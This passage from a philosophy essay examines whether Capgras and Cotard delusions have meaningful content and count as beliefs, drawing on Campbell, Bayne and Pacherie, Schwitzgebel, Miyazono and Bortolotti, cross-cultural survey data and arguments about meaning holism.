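Some patients do act violently on the delusion. Calkam, Igoumenou and Bell (2025), in *Delusional Misidentification Syndromes and Violent Offending*, searched for cases of severe violence and found 16 case reports. Thirteen of the patients had Capgras syndrome, and the most common offence was homicide. Because the review included only violent patients, it can't show how common violence is.

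Bayne and Pacherie need only a few patients who plainly acted on the belief to refute the claim that everyone with the delusion has lost his grip on the words. But the violence they cite fits too many interpretations. A man may strike a woman because she frightens him, whatever he means by "impostor". The 84-year-old patient whom Zigic and Aljukic describe is a better example, because he demanded to see his wife's identity card. People ask for an identity card only to find out who someone is, so his demand shows that he knew what he was asking. We can't infer from it whether the placid husband, who never looks for his wife, also understands his own words.

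### How the story sounds to the patient

Many patients can see how implausible they sound. In 1979, Alexander, Stuss and Benson reported the case of a man with a head injury who said that near-duplicates had replaced his wife and children. When they asked what he would think if someone else told him such a story, he answered that he would find it extremely hard to believe. Bayne and Pacherie take such remarks as a sign that patients understand what they are saying. A person has to know roughly what a sentence means to other people to see that it would strike them as absurd. The tourist who misuses "the Statue of Liberty" shows no such awareness.

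A person can know what a sentence means to others and use it differently. If the man were doing this, we would expect him to explain the difference, as people do when they say "I don't mean it literally". He didn't withdraw the story or offer a milder version.

Finally, Bayne and Pacherie ask what the Capgras patient could believe, if not that an impostor has replaced his wife. No other translation seems to fit better. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks his words have a new meaning, since that person ought to be able to tell us something about it. It is much weaker against someone who thinks the words have no meaning, because she doesn't need a rival translation. In her view, the English sentence seems to report his belief only because he and his doctor make the same sounds.

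Philosophers have proposed a rival translation for the Cotard delusion. Bongiorno and Parrott describe an approach they call content empiricism, on which a delusional statement has meaning only if we can trace it to the speaker's experience. We might then translate "I am dead" as "I don't feel like I have a body". This would make an impossible claim intelligible, and the patient would no longer be wrong. But she could say that herself, and like the Capgras husband, she insists on the stronger claim.

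### JK and her heartbeat

The Cotard patient JK, whom Andrew Young and Kate Leafhead described in 1996, is a harder case for Campbell's critics than the Capgras husband. While she claimed to be dead, they asked her whether she could feel her heart beat, whether she felt hot or cold, and whether she could tell when her bladder was full. She said she could, but that since she had these feelings even though she was dead, they couldn't be evidence that she was alive.

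The Capgras husband may never have considered the evidence that would prove him wrong, but JK considered the evidence against her claim and denied that it was evidence. A beating heart is about as good a sign of life as there is, so someone who gives it no weight seems to have dropped part of what gives "dead" its meaning. Her answers are also evidence against translating "I am dead" as "I feel as if I have no body", because she reported several ordinary bodily feelings.

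But JK didn't reason like the stranger with "alpha". When Young and Leafhead asked whether they would feel their own hearts beat if they were dead, she thought they wouldn't, and said that her experience was unique to her. So she kept the usual connection between death and a stopped heart for everyone else and treated herself as an exception. People often allow exceptions to general truths without changing what a word means, as when we call penguins birds although they can't fly.

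The comparison works as long as enough of what usually follows from being dead still applies to her. A penguin still has feathers and lays eggs, like other birds. JK had to make many exceptions for herself, since she was also talking, thinking and answering questions. If she had added that being dead made no difference to what she would eat, where she would live or what would happen to her, her sentence would have meant almost nothing. Other Cotard patients do draw some of the usual conclusions, as when they stop eating or wonder whether the hospital is heaven. The word "dead" still affects what they infer, even though they ignore the best evidence that they are alive.

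### Delusions as framework propositions

Campbell looked to Ludwig Wittgenstein's last notes, *On Certainty*, to explain this kind of resistance. Wittgenstein observed that people don't test all their beliefs in the same way. A historian who wants to date a letter takes for granted that the earth existed long before she was born. She has never tested this, and it is hard to see how she could, because old documents are evidence only if there was a past in which someone wrote them. Philosophers call such claims framework propositions, or hinges, from Wittgenstein's remark that a door can turn only if its hinges stay put.

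Campbell proposed that a delusion is a framework proposition that only the patient holds. Brain damage produces the delusion directly, and the delusion then alters his experience. On this account, the wife feels wrong to her husband because he already takes her for someone else. Campbell called this view rationalism, and it reverses the empiricist's order of events.

Bayne and Pacherie separated the claim about what causes a delusion from the claim about its role in the patient's thinking. They objected that if brain damage could cause a belief directly, patients should have delusions about anything people have beliefs about, yet the same few themes recur. It is also hard to see how a husband's false belief about his wife could weaken his bodily response to her face. Ohlhorst answers that some psychiatric disorders do produce delusions on almost any subject, but he accepts that the causal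 claim is the weak point. He gives it up as a general account and defends only the claim about the delusion's role.

That role gives "impostor" a new meaning. Suppose the husband takes it as given that the woman isn't his wife. When she describes the honeymoon correctly, he concludes that impostors can know about honeymoons, not that he was wrong. When she shows him her identity card, he decides that impostors can get those too. Each time he protects the delusion, he changes what follows from calling someone an impostor, and on Campbell's view the word's meaning changes along with its links to other beliefs.

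Campbell compares this with the scientific revolutions that the historian Thomas Kuhn described. Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the sun, but not the earth, as a planet. When later astronomers called the earth a planet, they were partly using the word in a new way, and Kuhn thought that people on opposite sides of such a change partly talk past each other. But both groups used "planet" according to rules, whereas the stranger's "alpha" had none. So if delusions are framework propositions, the patient's words have content after all.

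Naomi Eilan, writing at about the same time, saw this as an advantage. The psychiatrist Karl Jaspers had held that the most serious delusions cannot be understood, and Eilan wanted to know how such patients could still have a mental life that we can describe. She answered that we can imagine the content of the delusion as a certainty and then follow the patient's reasoning some of the way. She also suggested that emotion can turn a belief into such a certainty. A jealous man may begin with a suspicion about his partner that evidence could remove, and end up certain that she has betrayed him and interpreting everything she does accordingly.

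Eilan's method seems to work best if the patient's words have kept their usual meaning. When we try to follow JK by supposing that we are dead and can still feel our hearts beat, we use "dead" in our own sense, which is why the exercise is so difficult. If JK meant something else by the word, we would need to learn her meaning before we could suppose anything.

Robert Klee thought that only some delusions need this treatment. He explained the more ordinary ones, such as the conviction that the state has treated one unjustly, as beliefs in one part of a divided mind, and kept the alien framework for stark cases such as the Cotard delusion. Jakob Hohwy replied that delusions of a single kind can include both ordinary and stark cases. One man with paranoid delusions thinks that a security agency is tapping his phone, while another thinks that the Spanish Inquisition is monitoring his every thought.

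### A framework that applies to one person

Bayne and Pacherie accepted that delusions resist evidence as framework propositions do, but saw no further resemblance. Patients often find their own delusions hard to believe, but nobody has that difficulty with a framework proposition such as "I have a body". Framework propositions also affect nearly everything else a person thinks, whereas patients with a single delusion often carry on almost as before. Psychiatrists call this double bookkeeping, because the patient seems to keep one set of accounts for the delusion and another for daily life.

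Ohlhorst answers both objections by making the framework proposition very narrow. The Cotard patient is certain that *she* is dead, although she talks and breathes. She isn't certain of the general claim that some dead people talk and breathe, and she keeps her old views about everyone else. This fits JK closely, and it explains why a patient would find the same story absurd if someone else told it. On this account, the patient speaks our language but draws different conclusions from a few words when she applies them to herself. Ohlhorst calls the result local incommensurability.

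The account is less successful with patients who feel something is odd about their own story even as they tell it, because even a narrow framework proposition should seem obvious to the one person it concerns.

Ohlhorst also says that such narrow propositions have few consequences. If a man thinks that God has chosen him, for example, nothing follows about anybody else. That is fair for some delusions, but not for the Capgras delusion. If an impostor has replaced a man's wife, then his real wife is somewhere else or dead, and someone ought to look for her. These consequences concern him directly, so he should draw them even from a framework proposition about himself alone, but the placid husband doesn't.

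Tim Thornton argued in 2008 that the idea of an abnormal framework can't help us understand anyone. Our own framework propositions, he says, set the limits of what makes sense to us. If we try to consider the denial of one of them, we have only a form of words that contradicts everything we would use to understand it, not a strange thought. Ohlhorst thinks this underestimates our imagination. People took it for granted for centuries that space obeys Euclid's geometry, yet mathematicians worked out geometries in which it doesn't.

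The geometry example helps Ohlhorst less than it seems to. Mathematicians wrote down the axioms of the new geometries and agreed on what followed from them, so anyone could learn the rules. Patients rarely state their rules. JK did state one, that her heartbeat doesn't count against her being dead, and an interpreter can work with that. If a patient stated none, the interpreter would have to invent them, and she couldn't tell whether she had understood him or made up a meaning for his words.

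Thornton's other argument addresses this difficulty by comparing framework propositions with rules of grammar. A rule of grammar exists because a community shares it, so a person who follows a rule alone has no grammar, rather than a deviant one. He thinks the patient's delusion can't work as a framework proposition for anybody, because nobody shares it. Ohlhorst replies that Thornton has confused language with knowledge. Language exists to share information, so its rules stop working when nobody shares them, but a person can reason alone by rules of her own, just as someone clever enough could play chess against herself in her head.

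On this reply, a delusion can still govern what a patient doubts and accepts, but the rules of language must be shared, which makes a private change of meaning harder to defend. If "dead" gets its meaning from a shared practice, JK can't give it a new one just by reasoning with it in her own way. It would be more natural to say that she uses the common word and reasons badly with it. Ohlhorst himself mentions a weaker view that fits this description, which treats delusions only as certainties the patient can't doubt and makes no claim about meaning.

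John Rhodes and Richard Gipps have proposed that deluded people have lost the normal framework propositions rather than acquired abnormal ones. Sofia Jeppsson, a philosopher who has had delusions, reports that hers felt like this, much as if she really had the doubts of a philosophical sceptic. Rhodes and Gipps's proposal gives better support than Campbell's own argument for the conclusion that some deluded speech has no content, because a person who takes nothing for granted has no settled way of testing anything.

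Lisa Bortolotti objects that if patients had lost the certainties that hold their beliefs in place, their delusions ought to keep changing, but many are remarkably stable. Thomas Fuchs describes two stages in schizophrenia that would explain this. First the patient's ordinary certainties stop working. Later he settles on a new certainty, the delusion, which gives his experience some order again. If Fuchs is right, a patient's speech would be hardest to interpret while the delusion was forming. By the time he could calmly repeat the same sentence to one doctor after another, the sentence would have a regular use again.

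### Campbell without the rationality requirement

Campbell later changed his view of the link between rationality and the mind. In *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, he applies to the mind a theory on which one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. His example in the chapter *What does rationality have to do with psychological causation?* (2009) is a person who believes that a man is stroking his chin, and also believes that the man thinks he needs a shave. The first belief is a cause of the second if removing the first would also remove the second, whether or not the first is a good reason for the second.

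Campbell compares the demand for rational connections with the old idea that one piece of matter can move another only by pushing it. We are puzzled when objects act on each other at a distance or when one belief produces another for no good reason, but he argues that our puzzlement doesn't show that either is impossible. In his view, we are entitled to talk of beliefs and desires because they work as control variables, meaning that changes in them have large, specific and systematic effects, as turning a steering wheel does on the direction of a car.

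In this chapter Campbell drops rationality as a condition on attributing beliefs. He allows that people often believe things for good reasons, but thinks a state can count as a belief without fitting into a rational pattern. This removes much of the support for his 2001 argument. If a belief can have causes and effects that make no sense, the husband's failure to reason well about his wife is no longer a reason to doubt that he believes she is an impostor.

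However, control variables don't by themselves explain why the husband's state has that particular content. Suppose a drug removed his conviction, and he then stopped avoiding the woman and called her by his wife's name. We would know that the conviction had controlled his behaviour. But the same change would follow if he had never believed anything about impostors and the drug had restored the warmth he used to feel towards her. To choose between these descriptions, an interpreter would have to look at the details of what the state controls, such as whether it once led him to wonder where his wife was. That would mean asking whether his behaviour makes sense given the belief, which is the kind of question Campbell hoped to avoid.

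### Which steps survive

We can still say that grasp of a term controls reasoning, if we mean only that there must be some pattern in how a person reasons with the term. The stranger's "alpha" shows why there must be one. But the pattern doesn't have to include any particular check. Hilary Putnam pointed out that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet he could still wonder whether a tree was an elm. Similarly, a husband who could no longer check his wife's memories, for instance because of amnesia, could still understand the question of who she was.

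The claim that shared memories are the standard check is therefore too strong. They are one good check, along with a person's appearance, her identity papers, the word of other people and perhaps a feeling of familiarity. Some patients clearly use at least one of these checks, and nobody has shown that the rest couldn't.

Inferring from this that the patient no longer knows what the words mean also overlooks how much he can still do with them. Vilatta (2017), in *Un enfoque davidsoniano de los delirios*, defends Davidson's view that we can identify an irrational belief only against a rational background, and argues that patients with the Capgras delusion keep such a background. The husband knows that a wife is a particular woman, that he married her and that a lookalike would be someone else. If his use of the words had broken down as completely as the use of "alpha", he couldn't tell his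 doctor any of this.

So Campbell hasn't shown that the husband's words lack content, and the proposal about framework propositions gives little reason to think they have new content. Part of his conclusion may still hold for some patients. He said we can't state *precisely* what the husband believes, and a sentence's content can be clear in some respects and unsettled in others.

An interpreter could ask the husband where his wife is. He might say that she is at her mother's, that somebody has killed her, or that he lies awake trying to work it out. Any of these answers would show that by "impostor" he means someone who has replaced a real woman who still has to be accounted for. But suppose he can't see why anyone would ask, says each time that he hasn't thought about it, and isn't hiding anything. Then his words would still mean that this woman isn't his wife, but there might be no fact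 about whether they also mean that his wife is somewhere else.

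## Whether a belief can lack its usual effects on conduct

Suppose the Capgras husband understands the sentence "she is not my wife" and means by it what anyone else would. He might still not believe it, since a person can understand a sentence and only imagine that it is true. To decide whether he believes it, an interpreter has to ask what effects beliefs usually have, and how many of them a state can lack and still be a belief.

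### What delusions do and fail to do

Beliefs usually respond to evidence, support inferences, guide action and lead to sincere reports. Delusions nearly always lead to sincere reports too. Miyazono and Bortolotti (2014), in *The Causal Role Argument against Doxasticism about Delusions*, point out that patients also tend to regard their delusions as beliefs. They discuss a woman who denied that her left hand belonged to her, and they are sure she would have said that she believed this, not that she was imagining it.

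Delusions respond much less well to evidence. Maura Tumulty, in *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief*, cites a 1993 study in which interviewers confronted 79 patients with something that might contradict their delusions. Fifty-four ignored it and 20 changed how sure they were. Only one explained the contradiction in a way that fitted the delusion, which is what Tumulty would expect a believer to do. But of the 23 patients who sometimes acted on their delusions, 12 changed how sure they were, compared with eight of the 56 who didn't act on them. Delusions that guide action therefore seem more likely to respond to evidence, and it may be a mistake to treat all delusions alike.

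Some patients reason well from their delusions. Scientific American describes a man who became convinced that he had died while recovering from a motorcycle accident. When he and his mother moved from Edinburgh to South Africa, he took the heat as confirmation that he was in hell, a sensible inference for someone sure that he was dead. Other patients reason their way towards the delusion. *Cotard Delusion in the Context of Schizophrenia* (Bott, Keller and colleagues, 2016) describes a 58-year-old veteran who believed that life was an attribute of God and inferred that, being human, he must be dead.

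Other patients fail to draw even obvious conclusions. Miyazono and Bortolotti mention a young woman with the Cotard delusion who accepted that dead people can't move or talk, but kept saying she was dead. Tumulty describes a woman who saw no problem in claiming both that her husband had died and that he was in hospital with her.

The evidence on action is just as mixed. In one study that Tumulty cites, 96 of 100 patients with persecutory delusions said they had done something in the past month to protect themselves from the supposed threat. Miyazono and Bortolotti describe a man who was convinced he had a second head belonging to his wife's gynaecologist. He attacked it with an axe, then tried to shoot it, and ended up in hospital with gunshot wounds. But Tumulty also reports that 30% of the Capgras patients in two studies felt friendly towards the supposed impostor. One man was grateful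 to his absent wife for arranging such a nice substitute.

In a group of 79 patients with various delusions, 40% said they hadn't acted on their main delusion in the past month. People who knew them said that half the patients hadn't. These figures are rough, because patients and the people who knew them often disagreed about which actions came from the delusion.

### If it isn't belief

Miyazono and Bortolotti set out the main argument against calling delusions beliefs as follows:

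1. Many delusions fail to play the causal role of belief.
2. A mental state is a belief only if it plays that role.
3. Therefore, many delusions are not beliefs.

Philosophers who accept this conclusion have to say what attitude the husband has instead. If Gregory Currie is right that the husband mistakes an imagining for a belief, the husband's false belief is about his own mind rather than his wife.

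Currie's proposal explains a good deal, because people don't need evidence to imagine something, can imagine things that contradict their beliefs, and don't usually act on what they imagine. On this proposal, the husband reports his delusion sincerely because he thinks he believes it. The proposal also fits the inference about hell. Noordhof, in *Delusion and Nondoxasticism*, attributes to Currie the view that imagination re-creates beliefs independently of the ways they normally arise. A re-created belief could support the same inferences as a real one, as when a reader works out that the butler in a novel is lying. The man in South Africa used the real weather as a premise, but pretence can also draw on real things, as when a child who pretends that the rug is the sea uses real cushions as islands. The man's reasoning is good evidence that his words had content, but weaker evidence that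 he believed them.

Currie has more trouble with the man who shot at his second head. He can say that an imagining sometimes leads a person to act much as a belief would, but the more it does so, the less reason there is to deny that it is a belief. The placid husband raises the opposite problem. The blog post *Imagination and delusion* argues that someone who thinks he believes something will normally come to believe it as a result. Currie therefore has to explain why the husband's imagining stays cut off from the rest of his reasoning after he has mistaken it for a belief.

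Andy Egan proposes that delusions are partly like beliefs and partly like imaginings, and calls them "bimaginations". "Belief" and "imagining" each stand for a set of causes and effects that normally occur together. Brain damage might separate these causes and effects, leaving a state that produces sincere assertions, as a belief does, but, like some imaginings, does not respond to evidence. Egan thinks such mixtures are rare because they would harm the people who had them.

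This fits the husband quite well. However, if a bimagination can combine the two sets of features in any proportion, the label does little to help an interpreter predict what the husband will do next. The label also seems unnecessary for a patient with a persecutory delusion who worries about the threat, reasons about it and takes precautions.

Eric Schwitzgebel doesn't think mixed cases need a new label. In *Mad Belief?* (2011), he asks us to suppose that a woman called Daiyu believes most pearls are white. The belief came from watching the sun set over the Pacific for four seconds. It never leads her to say or think that pearls are white, and she wouldn't suggest pearls to a friend who wanted white jewellery. Instead, it makes the left side of her body flush when she is on the telephone, and makes her say "seventeen" when someone asks for a number between one and twenty.

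Schwitzgebel concludes that Daiyu doesn't have this belief at all. He thinks a belief can come about in any way but must have roughly the usual effects of a belief in the person who holds it. This seems right about Daiyu, but her case doesn't count against the view of Smithies and colleagues that a disposition to feel convinced is enough for belief. Daiyu has no such disposition, since she would say that most pearls are black.

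We can imagine a series of people between Daiyu and an ordinary believer, each showing slightly more of the belief's usual effects than the last. Schwitzgebel doubts that a sharp line anywhere in the series separates those who believe from those who don't. He compares "believes" with "tall". If someone asks whether a man of five foot eleven is tall, the best answer may be to give his height. If someone asks whether the husband believes his wife is an impostor, the best answer may likewise be to describe what he says, feels and does. According to Schwitzgebel, once we have listed all the husband's dispositions, there is no further fact about whether he believes it.

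Lisa Bortolotti objects that this makes it hard to say whether a deluded person acted intentionally, which matters for ethics and policy. Schwitzgebel replies that it should be hard in many such cases. Porcher recommends studying how delusions arise instead of debating whether they are beliefs. He would keep the language of belief for practical settings where it is indispensable, such as therapy and the courts.

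Germán Berrios thinks delusional statements have no content. His view would also remove the conflict with the husband's conduct, but it makes the inference about hell very hard to explain. If "I am dead" had no content, the heat couldn't have confirmed anything that followed from it. Miyazono and Bortolotti add that we need to distinguish delusions from jargon aphasia, a language disorder that makes people say strange things. The woman who disowned her hand had no such disorder, and they think she said strange things because she believed them.

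### Beliefs that don't work properly

Miyazono and Bortolotti think delusions may well be beliefs, and they challenge both premises of the argument. They object to the second premise that, although we usually find out what people believe from the causes and effects of their beliefs, this doesn't make those causes and effects part of what a belief is. Similarly, a broken thermometer makes it hard to tell the temperature of a room but doesn't change it.

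Miyazono and Bortolotti also describe teleo-functionalism, a theory on which a belief can fail to do what beliefs usually do. It defines a belief as a state whose function is to represent the world accurately and guide action, whether or not it succeeds. Similarly, a kidney that has stopped filtering blood is still a kidney, because natural selection shaped kidneys to filter blood. Evolution didn't select the husband's particular conviction, so they ask whether the mechanisms that produce and use ordinary beliefs also produce and use delusions.

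The same mechanism may produce delusions and ordinary beliefs, even if it is faulty in delusions, because both seem to arise in response to experience. Capgras patients seem to form their delusion in response to a weak bodily reaction to a familiar face. The psychiatrist Shitij Kapur proposed that in schizophrenia, abnormal dopamine signals make trivial events seem important, and patients form delusions to explain this.

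This evidence doesn't rule out imagining, because a strange experience could also prompt someone to imagine an impostor. Nor does it show how patients use their delusions, which Miyazono and Bortolotti admit needs much more research. The placid husband is a problem because of how he uses his conviction. It may be a malfunctioning belief if the mechanisms that guide his actions take it as an input but are damaged. But if they never take it as an input, the comparison with a failing kidney gives us little reason to call it a belief.

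Peter Clutton's *A new defence of doxasticism about delusions* rejects the usual conditions on belief altogether. Like Smithies and colleagues, Clutton relies on a view that ties belief to conscious experience. On this view, the husband would be a believer if he feels convinced, but what he believes would then be separate from most of what we want to predict.

### Why a believer might do nothing

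Miyazono and Bortolotti dispute the first premise. They argue that a belief leads to action only when the person is also motivated to act, and schizophrenia often damages motivation. A patient may be depressed, anxious or no longer confident that he can achieve anything. He may be isolated, with nobody willing to help. It can also be unclear what acting on a delusion would involve. Someone who thinks she is dead can lie still, but she can't really behave as a dead person does.

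They also make the familiar point that a standard strict enough to exclude delusions would exclude many ordinary beliefs. Tumulty (2012) answers a similar argument of Bortolotti's by suggesting that neither the delusions nor the ordinary states they resemble are really beliefs. We can't choose between these conclusions on the basis of the resemblance alone, so we need some other reason for setting the standard at a particular level.

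Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie tried to provide one in 2005 using Schwitzgebel's own theory, which holds that to believe something is to have a cluster of dispositions. They argued that dispositions show only in suitable circumstances, and that a deluded patient's circumstances are unusual. The husband may be disposed to call the police about his missing wife but keep quiet because he fears being sent to a psychiatric hospital. If so, his silence doesn't count against his having the belief.

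Tumulty replies that Bayne and Pacherie overlook the difference between hiding a disposition and losing it. Someone who is planning a surprise party doesn't mention it in front of the guest of honour, but she is still disposed to say how well the plans are going. But a man who took a vow of silence 20 years ago may no longer have any disposition to state his beliefs. If so, the vow explains his silence by explaining why he lost the disposition. To show that the husband believes what he says, Bayne and Pacherie need explanations of the first kind, in which the disposition is still there but hidden.

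Fear of the psychiatric hospital can be an explanation of this kind, but only if the husband also thinks that he couldn't look for his wife from there. Otherwise, a man who loved his wife and thought someone had abducted her would probably accept the risk. Lack of motivation is harder to classify. Some patients may be like an engine without fuel, which keeps all its dispositions and runs as soon as someone fills the tank. But research on schizophrenia suggests that people sometimes lack motivation because they have trouble seeing a benefit as important or keeping it in mind. If the husband can't hold the thought that his wife is missing long enough to fear for her, he lacks some of the dispositions that make up that belief.

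The same distinction applies to the longer list of causes that Miyazono and Bortolotti give. A man who has lost confidence in himself may believe that his wife is missing but not look for her because he sees no way to find her. But their list also includes conviction that comes and goes, and conflicting attitudes towards the delusion. These explain why he doesn't act by suggesting that he doesn't fully believe it, which supports the first premise of the argument that the list was meant to weaken.

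### Convenient descriptions and everyday norms

Bayne and Pacherie could admit that the husband lacks some of the dispositions but say that the missing ones don't matter much. Schwitzgebel's theory seems to allow this. He describes a girl who has memorised that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure whether they were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. We can tell her teacher that she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620, because the teacher wants to know how she will do in a test on dates. The same words might mislead a psychologist studying children's ideas about race.

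Tumulty argues that this kind of permission is too weak for Bayne and Pacherie's purpose, which was to show that Currie was wrong. If "he believes it" is only a convenient summary for a particular listener, "he imagines it" may be just as good a summary for another.

The difference between believing and imagining needs a firmer basis, and Tumulty looks for it in the norms of everyday psychology. People expect a believer to behave in certain ways, criticise him when he doesn't, and correct themselves when others criticise them. If someone announces a drought while looking for his rain boots to go puddle jumping, his friends will ask him to explain himself. These shared expectations help settle which dispositions matter most to belief. But they also seem to require a man who believes his wife has been abducted to worry about her and look for her. If so, the norms that a dispositional theory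 needs to distinguish belief from imagination also prevent it from counting the husband's delusion as a belief in a serious sense.

This is a good objection to Bayne and Pacherie's use of the theory. But it doesn't rule out that some patients believe their delusions, since some have most of the relevant dispositions. It also depends on a claim about what everyday norms require.

### What ordinary people say about Don

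Rose, Machery and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, tested how people attribute belief when words and conduct conflict. They surveyed 5,788 people in 26 samples from 22 countries, using 17 languages. Most samples came from industrialised societies, but they also included Bedouin in Israel and the Nasa people of Colombia.

All participants read about Don, who has been married to Katherine for ten years. A car crash leaves him with a brain injury, and although he recovers nearly all his abilities, he tells his friends, family and doctors that an impostor has replaced his wife. In one version of the story, he now refuses to eat with her, go to the cinema with her or share a bed with her. In the other, he still does all these things and lives in the same house as her. Each participant read one randomly chosen version and then had to say either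 that Don believes Katherine is an impostor or that he doesn't.

The researchers excluded 234 people who misunderstood the story. When Don's conduct matched his words, 91% of the other 5,554 said he believed what he said, and 80% still said so when it didn't. In the mismatched version, a clear majority attributed the belief at every site except Iran, where people were divided, and Guangzhou, China, where they chose belief only slightly more often than chance. An earlier American study also found that people overwhelmingly attribute belief in such cases.

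Rose and colleagues conclude that if someone sincerely asserts something, people attribute the belief to him regardless of his other behaviour. They consider that behaviour only when he says nothing or they doubt his sincerity.

This is too simple, because conduct did affect some people's answers. In Rose and colleagues' own data, the share of people who denied that Don believed it rose from 9% to 20% when his conduct didn't match his words. The difference was detectable at 16 of the 26 sites. It was small at most of these, but it was 27 percentage points in Mongolia and 34 in Guangzhou. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that a minority may not rank the evidence this way, perhaps depending on culture and language.

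The results are strong evidence against the claim, made by some philosophers without collecting data, that ordinary people don't attribute belief in cases like this. They are less useful for choosing between the rival accounts of delusion. The question offered only two answers, so someone who thought that Don half believed it, or imagined it and mistook this for belief, could not say so. The story also leaves out whether Don looked for his real wife. People could easily suppose that he stayed with Katherine out of habit or need, but the placid husband's failure to look for his wife is harder to explain.

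How much the survey bears on belief itself depends on the theory. For Lewis, everyday assumptions about the mind define belief, so evidence about those assumptions is relevant, though a quick answer about one strange case may not reveal all of them. For Miyazono and Bortolotti's teleo-functionalist, belief depends on the functions of mechanisms in the brain. Surveying people can't reveal those functions, just as asking them whether whales are fish can't settle what whales are. Schwitzgebel could accept that people attribute belief mainly on the basis of speech and still argue that the concept is worth having because it covers how a person acts, feels and reasons in general.

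Tumulty's objection seems the most vulnerable to these results, because it relies on what everyday norms require. But she had already offered another explanation for why people talk of belief in such cases. People who know that a man has a brain injury may apply a lower standard than usual and say "he believes it" without expecting him to behave as a believer would. The story about Don mentions his brain injury before it mentions the impostor. Researchers could test her explanation by asking people what Don will do if a stranger tells him where his real wife is. If they say he believes that Katherine is an impostor but don't expect him to go and look, they are using "believes" without most of the predictions that usually come with it.

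## Whether functional-role theories make content too holistic

Suppose the Capgras husband's conviction responds to evidence and guides his actions as beliefs usually do. That would make it a belief, but it wouldn't explain why it is about an impostor and not about the weather. Ned Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, illustrates the difference with a lottery. Believing that you will win and wanting to win have the same content but different effects, since only the believer test-drives a Ferrari. This difference in effects makes one state a belief and the other a desire. Many functionalists think that causes and effects also explain why both states are about winning.

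On their view, a thought gets its content mainly from its inferential role, which is what the thinker infers from it and what she infers it from. The husband's thought is about an impostor partly because it would normally lead a person to conclude that the real wife is somewhere else. This role excludes effects unrelated to meaning, such as a gloomy thought weakening someone's immune system.

The idea fits the way people learn science. Nobody can define "force", "mass" and "momentum" for a student in words she already understands. She learns them together, along with ways of solving problems, and understands each one only when she can use it with the others. But if all words work like this, it is hard to see how two people could ever mean the same thing by a word.

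### The argument from holism

The argument against role theories of content has five steps:

1. At least some of the inferences a person draws with a word fix what she means by it.
2. No principled line separates the inferences that fix meaning from the rest.
3. So all of them fix it.
4. Any two people differ in some of their inferences, and so does one person before and after she learns something.
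5. So no two people mean the same by any word, and nobody can disagree with someone else, or change her mind, about one and the same claim.

Wright (2002), in *Fodor's Epistemic Intuitions of Analyticity*, notes that step 1 can come from a role theory or from verificationism, the view that a sentence's meaning is the method of checking it. Step 2 comes from Quine. "Bachelors are unmarried" looks true by definition and "bachelors dislike commitment" looks like an opinion about bachelors, but Quine denied that such sentences differ sharply in kind. Step 5 covers every word because inferences connect the whole vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) links "squirrel" to "animal", "animal" to "koala" and "koala" to "Australia". Someone who learned a new fact about Australia would therefore slightly change what she meant by "squirrel".

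Taken literally, this would make ordinary reasoning impossible. A woman who used to say "Dogs are good pets" and now denies it wouldn't have changed her mind, because she would no longer mean the same thing by "dogs". Nobody could validly infer anything new, because the words in the conclusion would no longer mean what they meant in the premises. Neither the Capgras husband and his doctor nor any two healthy people could contradict each other, so the argument can't show that delusions have a special effect on meaning.

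Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore discussed such arguments at length in their book *Holism* (1991). They used the conclusion, which they didn't accept, as a reason to reject role theories. Boghossian, in *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, quotes their verdict that role theories are false if Quine is right that there is no analytic/synthetic distinction. They suspected that Quine was right.

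They also argued that inferential roles don't combine the way meanings do. We understand "pet fish" by combining the meanings of "pet" and "fish". People infer that a pet fish weighs less than three ounces, but they don't infer this about pets or fish in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block replied that "weighs less than three ounces if it's a fish" may be part of the role of "pet". Excluding it already assumes that holism is false.

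Step 3 doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2. Block points out that no principled line separates bald men from other men, yet nobody concludes that everyone is bald. He adds that if an inference can help fix meaning only by being true by definition, and nothing is true by definition, then no inference fixes meaning. That would refute both holists and those who think only a few special inferences fix meaning.

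Step 5 also needs the premise that any change in what determines a meaning changes the meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that holists must assume this. All the votes in an election together determine who wins, but the winner usually stays the same if one voter changes her mind. All of a person's inferences might together determine what she means in the same way, without every small change making a difference. Someone who thinks that a word's meaning is its inferential role has to accept the premise, but someone who thinks only that the role determines the meaning doesn't.

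### Mrs T

Some cases suggest that the content of one belief depends on many others. In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book, Stephen Stich describes Mrs T, who had worked for his family. She was a young woman when an assassin killed the American president William McKinley in 1901, and the news shocked her deeply. In her seventies her memory began to fail, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. A few weeks before she died, she could still say that McKinley was assassinated. But she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether she had died, because she no longer remembered what dying was.

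Nearly everyone Stich asked said that Mrs T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. This is a problem for theories on which a state's content depends on what it would do in combination with other beliefs. Stich supposes that her disease only erased memories. If she got them back, "McKinley was assassinated" would again lead her to conclude that he was dead. The state's potential effects haven't changed, so these theories imply that she still has the belief. If the majority is right, content also depends on which other beliefs a person actually has.

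Stich also imagines a series of men called Dave, each of whom has lost more of his powers of inference than the last. The eighth Dave still agrees that if it's raining he should take his umbrella, and he still notices when it is, but he never concludes that he should take it. Stich is inclined to say that this Dave no longer has the belief about the umbrella. The Cotard patient JK is more like Dave than like Mrs T, because JK hadn't forgotten what usually follows from being dead but didn't draw those conclusions about herself.

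Mrs T's case doesn't show that every belief matters to content. She had lost nearly everything she knew about death, so her case fits equally well with the view that a few central inferences, including the inference that the victim is dead, fix the meaning of "assassinated".

Stich's evidence is informal, and he found that people's judgements shift with the way he tells a story. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, the next chapter of his book, he imagines that Mrs T sees her husband apparently receiving painful electric shocks. An experimenter tells her to stop them by pressing a red button if McKinley was assassinated and a green one if he wasn't. She rushes to the red button, and Stich thinks we can hardly avoid saying she does so because she believes McKinley was assassinated. But she could choose correctly by matching the experimenter's words to the sentence she remembers, without knowing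 what either means. In a better test, the experimenter would tell her to press the red button if McKinley is dead. If she then had no idea what to do, her success with the first instruction would be little evidence of what she believed.

### Five inferences from "dead"

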